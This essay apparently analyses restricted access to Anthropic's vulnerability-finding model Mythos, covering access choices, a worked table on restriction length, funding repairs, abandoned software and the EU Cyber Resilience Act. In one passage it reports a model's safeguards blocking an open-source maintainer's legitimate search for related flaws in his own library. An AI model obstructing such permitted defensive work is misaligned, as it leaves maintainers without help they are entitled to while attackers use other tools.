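In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. Results from AISI and Epoch AI partly contradict this, though OpenAI made a comparable jump the same month. Schneier also criticises Anthropic for withholding details while almost none of the flaws had a patch. Anthropic's ledger and dashboard address only part of that criticism. A commenter on the post fairly pointed out that, without the missing data, Schneier couldn't establish his own claim about Mythos either.

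If Schneier is right, the restriction did little good or harm, because attackers and small vendors outside Glasswing already had equally good models. Those vendors would have missed out mainly on the free credits.

Many security professionals made a similar argument when the US government cut off foreign users' access to Anthropic's models in June. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organised an open letter against the order, and nearly 150 security leaders signed it, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reports that they thought the order hurt defenders more than attackers. Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that "while defenders are bound by policy, attackers are not".

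This argument treats attackers as one group. An intelligence service may have a model nearly as capable as Mythos, but the open-weight models that ordinary criminals could download in July were still much worse at attacking hardened software. The argument is stronger for obscure plugins and other weak software that open-weight models can already break.

### Who should choose?

In *Anthropic Warned Big Companies About Mythos*, Scorah and Petras (2026) object that Anthropic turned to a handpicked group of companies, and they want workers and watchdogs to have a say. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* quotes Anthropic as saying, "We are not confident that everybody should have access right now." This explains why some people have to wait for access, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic should be the one to choose them.

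Letting a government decide who gets access is also risky, as the June order shows. A regional vendor might find a foreign government even harder to persuade than a company. Anthropic has since published what applicants for each tier of its programme must show, so a small vendor knows how to qualify, though it still has no say in the rules.

Another answer is to make sure that nobody can take access away. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* argues for this, while accepting that some limits on hacking are justified. Pesoli and colleagues add that defenders can't safely depend on a few leading providers for affordable prices, access or the ability to inspect how a model works. They recommend combining models, including open-weight ones, with older testing tools. But nobody can enforce limits on hacking once a model is available for download, so a vendor that wants guaranteed access has to accept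 that attackers will have it too.

### What maintainers could do with access

In *Introducing Project Glasswing*, Zemlin (2026), chief executive of the Linux Foundation, argues that open-source maintainers who could never afford the best security tools should get them free. The foundation supports open-source projects and is one of Glasswing's launch partners. Zemlin says that only organisations with large budgets and dedicated teams used to have such tools, while maintainers went without, even though hospitals and banks run their code. He also expects the models to write fixes as well as find flaws, and reports that Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer, found some AI-written patches "pretty good".

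Wider access would give maintainers better tools, but many are also short of time. Ferreira (2026) reports in *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers* that nearly half of critical open-source software depends on one or two low-paid people. Wider access can also add to their work by letting more strangers search the same popular code for flaws. In May, Linus Torvalds called the Linux kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers using the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws. The encryption project OpenSSL went from about nine security reports and enquiries a month to roughly 70, according to Poireault (2026) in *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*.

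Giving the model to maintainers first would reduce this problem, since they could fix many of the flaws before strangers reported them. Anthropic's free scanning service does roughly that, but only for projects that already keep up with their reports.

Releasing a model to everyone with safeguards avoids having to choose who gets it, but the safeguards can obstruct maintainers too. Anil Madhavapeddy wrote a fix for cohttp, a library for web programs written in OCaml. About ten minutes after the proposed fix became public, someone was testing his server for the flaw. *「漏れた情報」だけで攻撃が走る時代に、OSSの守り方は変わるのか* (technews, 2026) reports that Claude Fable's safeguards blocked an attempt to look for related problems, while the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro found several. The safeguards held up the maintainer but would not have stopped an attacker using DeepSeek. Vetted access would suit someone like Madhavapeddy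 better, and individuals can now apply for Anthropic's lowest tier.

Projects that can't run a model may get help from someone who can. The PHP Foundation, which funds work on the programming language, won a grant from the Linux Foundation's Alpha-Omega fund to scan projects written in PHP. The PHP Foundation's *One Month of Ecosystem Security Engineering* (2026) reports that its team talked to 35 maintainers and passed on hundreds of potential flaws. A team like this can learn how many reports a maintainer can handle before sending any.

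This works badly if the helper can find flaws but not fix them. Quincy Castro, head of security at Chainguard, told Poireault that banks with access to frontier models had found vulnerabilities that they were "not equipped to fix".

### How long should a restricted period last?

A simple example shows why no single length of restriction is right. Suppose insiders have 100 flaws in their products and outsiders have 200. Each open flaw causes one unit of harm a month with the tools attackers already have, and three units once attackers have a model as good as the restricted one. They get such a model when the developer releases the restricted one or someone else publishes an equivalent, whichever comes first.

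Outsiders who can use the model fix their flaws three months after they get it, and the rest never do. The table shows total harm over a year for different release dates.

| Insiders finish fixing after | Attackers get an equivalent after | Outside flaws whose makers could use access | Release at once | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6 months | 10% | 7,560 | 5,940 | 4,920 | 5,100 |
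| 3 months | 6 months | 80% | 3,780 | 3,420 | 3,660 | 5,100 |
| 6 months | 6 months | 80% | 4,680 | 4,320 | 3,960 | 5,400 |
| 3 months | 3 months | 10% | 7,560 | 5,940 | 6,120 | 6,300 |

If few outsiders could use the model, the developer should restrict access until attackers get an equivalent. If most outsiders could use it, three months of restriction is better, because insiders have finished their repairs by then and each further month delays the outsiders' repairs. If insiders are slower, six months is best. Restricting access after attackers have an equivalent only does harm.

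The developer can reduce harm further by giving capable outsiders access on the first day without releasing the model to everyone. If insiders finish after three months and attackers catch up after six, this cuts the lowest harm from 3,420 to 1,740 when 80% of outsiders can use access, but only from 4,920 to 4,680 when 10% can. If the wider access also led to a leak that gave attackers the model a month early, harm would be 1,820 in the 80% case, still far below 3,420. In the 10% case it would be 5,040, higher than the 4,920 expected without wider access.

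The example counts every flaw equally, but a flaw in Windows endangers far more people than one in a booking system. Giving the Windows flaw more weight strengthens the case for waiting until insiders have finished.

For most small vendors, Anthropic's restricted period lasted four to six months. The public got Fable 5 after about two months, as Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* notes, but couldn't use it for most security work. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four to six months too, so the restricted period was probably reasonable if few outsiders could have used the model, and too long if many could.

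Nobody has measured that share. By November, open-source maintainers had fixed about 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them, which suggests that the share is low among volunteers. It may be much higher among small companies with paid programmers, and they would have gained most from earlier vetted access. Some of their products are also weak enough for attackers to break with existing open-weight models, so any period of restricted access is too long for those products.

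### Paying for repairs

Pesoli and colleagues divide the cost of repairing a flaw into finding candidates, checking them, preparing a fix, and reviewing and releasing it. As an invented example, suppose each candidate costs $25 to find and $150 to check, and half are real. Each real flaw then costs $350 to find and check, plus $600 to fix and $300 to review and release, for a total of $1,250. Free access to the model saves the $50 spent on finding candidates, or 4%. A model that writes good patches would save more, but somebody still has to pay for most of the work.

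Quintin (2026), of the digital rights group EFF, argues in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source* that corporations should give open-source projects money and people. The proposal would help most where a maintainer exists but lacks time. *Personal protection and open source maintenance as AI speeds up vulnerability discovery* (2026) points out that the proposal does not specify an amount or a way of distributing the money. The PHP Foundation is more specific about who should pay: companies that build products with PHP, hosting and cloud providers, Linux distributors, and governments.

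Anthropic's spending shows how much easier it is for an AI company to give away use of its model than to pay for repairs. At Glasswing's launch, the company offered free use of its model worth as much as $100 million, while its donations to open-source security groups came to $4 million. Of the donations, $2.5 million went to Alpha-Omega and its partner OpenSSF, and $1.5 million went to the Apache Software Foundation. Divided among the 680 projects that had received Anthropic's reports by November, $4 million would be less than $6,000 each.

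Companies have since promised more, announcing five coalitions and initiatives within about two months in the summer of 2026, by Poireault's count. The largest known sum is $5 billion from IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat for Project Lightwell. Lightwell concentrates on the open-source packages that Red Hat's business customers use, so a library that none of them uses is unlikely to benefit.

Akrites, a Linux Foundation project, has a broader aim but has not published a budget. Its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, promise engineers or money and a shared team to coordinate reports, so that a maintainer deals with one partner instead of dozens of companies. Akrites' *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together* promises to measure success by how many systems install a patch, which is a better test than the number of flaws found or fixes published. But Akrites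 covers only critical open-source software. In September, the OpenJS Foundation started a similar industry-backed fund for bug bounties and maintainer support in JavaScript projects.

None of these schemes would help a closed-source accounting program that only one country uses. Even for open source, it is unclear how long the money will last. Nils Adermann, a PHP Foundation board member, worries that people will "not care enough to actually do anything about it", according to Slashdot's *Will AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Lead to Better Funding for Critical Open Source Projects?* (2026).

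### Abandoned and outdated copies

Akrites has also offered to act as "maintainer of last resort" for critical packages that have no maintainer. This is the most direct help available for unmaintained software, because it provides someone to receive a report and release a fix. But the offer is limited to critical packages, so it won't cover a plugin with 50 installations, even if all 50 belong to medical practices.

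Letting a volunteer take over a small project is cheaper, but the volunteer may be an attacker. In 2024, someone who had spent about two years helping the overworked maintainer of xz, a widely used compression tool, was found to have put a backdoor in it. For many small programs, it would be safer to announce that the program is discontinued, recommend a replacement and help users move their data. Removing the program from a download site is not enough, because installed copies keep running.

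Automatic updates reach users who would never read a security notice. Chrome downloads updates in the background and usually installs them when the user closes and reopens it. Websites are updated much less uniformly. According to *Personal protection and open source maintenance as AI speeds up vulnerability discovery*, after the PHP fixes in October the security firm Censys found about 32.5 million internet-facing services that reported an unsafe version, and another 61.3 million whose version it could not identify. Some of the 32.5 million were probably safe, because Linux distributors often repair an old version without changing its version number.

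Automatic updates can't help when nobody writes the fix, or when a product's maker never replaces an old copy of a library inside it. They also give anyone who takes over the update server a way into every customer's computer, as happened with the Ukrainian tax program M.E.Doc.

Firewall rules that block a known attack are one of the few measures that work when software has no fix. Madhavapeddy wants a way to send such rules to everyone within seconds of someone learning about a flaw. This could protect an abandoned web program if somebody has found the flaw and the site is behind a firewall that receives the rules. It would do little for a desktop program that opens a malicious file.

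### Duties on vendors

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers companies that sell software or connected devices in the EU, wherever they are based. Its reporting duties apply from 11 September 2026. A vendor that learns of attacks on a flaw in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours, send more details within 72 hours, and deliver a final report within 14 days of having a fix or workaround. These duties cover products already on the market as well as new ones.

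The main duties start on 11 December 2027. Vendors will have to provide security updates for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. They will also have to turn on automatic updates by default where suitable. A vendor that finds a flaw in an open-source component must tell the component's maintainers and share any fix it has written. Volunteer maintainers could then receive fixes as well as more reports.

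The Act puts pressure on small vendors that would never apply for a restricted model, but it doesn't pay for the work needed to comply. Fines for breaking the main rules can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, although small firms are exempt from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline. Some small vendors may decide that a product with few customers is no longer worth selling in the EU, which would leave its existing users with unmaintained software.

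Many kinds of unprotected software fall outside the Act. It does not cover open-source projects that volunteers run noncommercially, or regional software not sold in the EU. Most products sold before December 2027 are exempt from the update duties unless their makers change them substantially. The Act also can't produce fixes from vendors that have gone out of business.

The reporting duty could still help show whether attacks are shifting toward small vendors. A small vendor that discovers an attack must now report it to a national response team and the EU's cyber agency, even if no security company is watching its product. These reports aren't public, but if the agency published counts by vendor size, researchers could see whether small vendors' share of attacks was rising, at least among the attacks that vendors notice.
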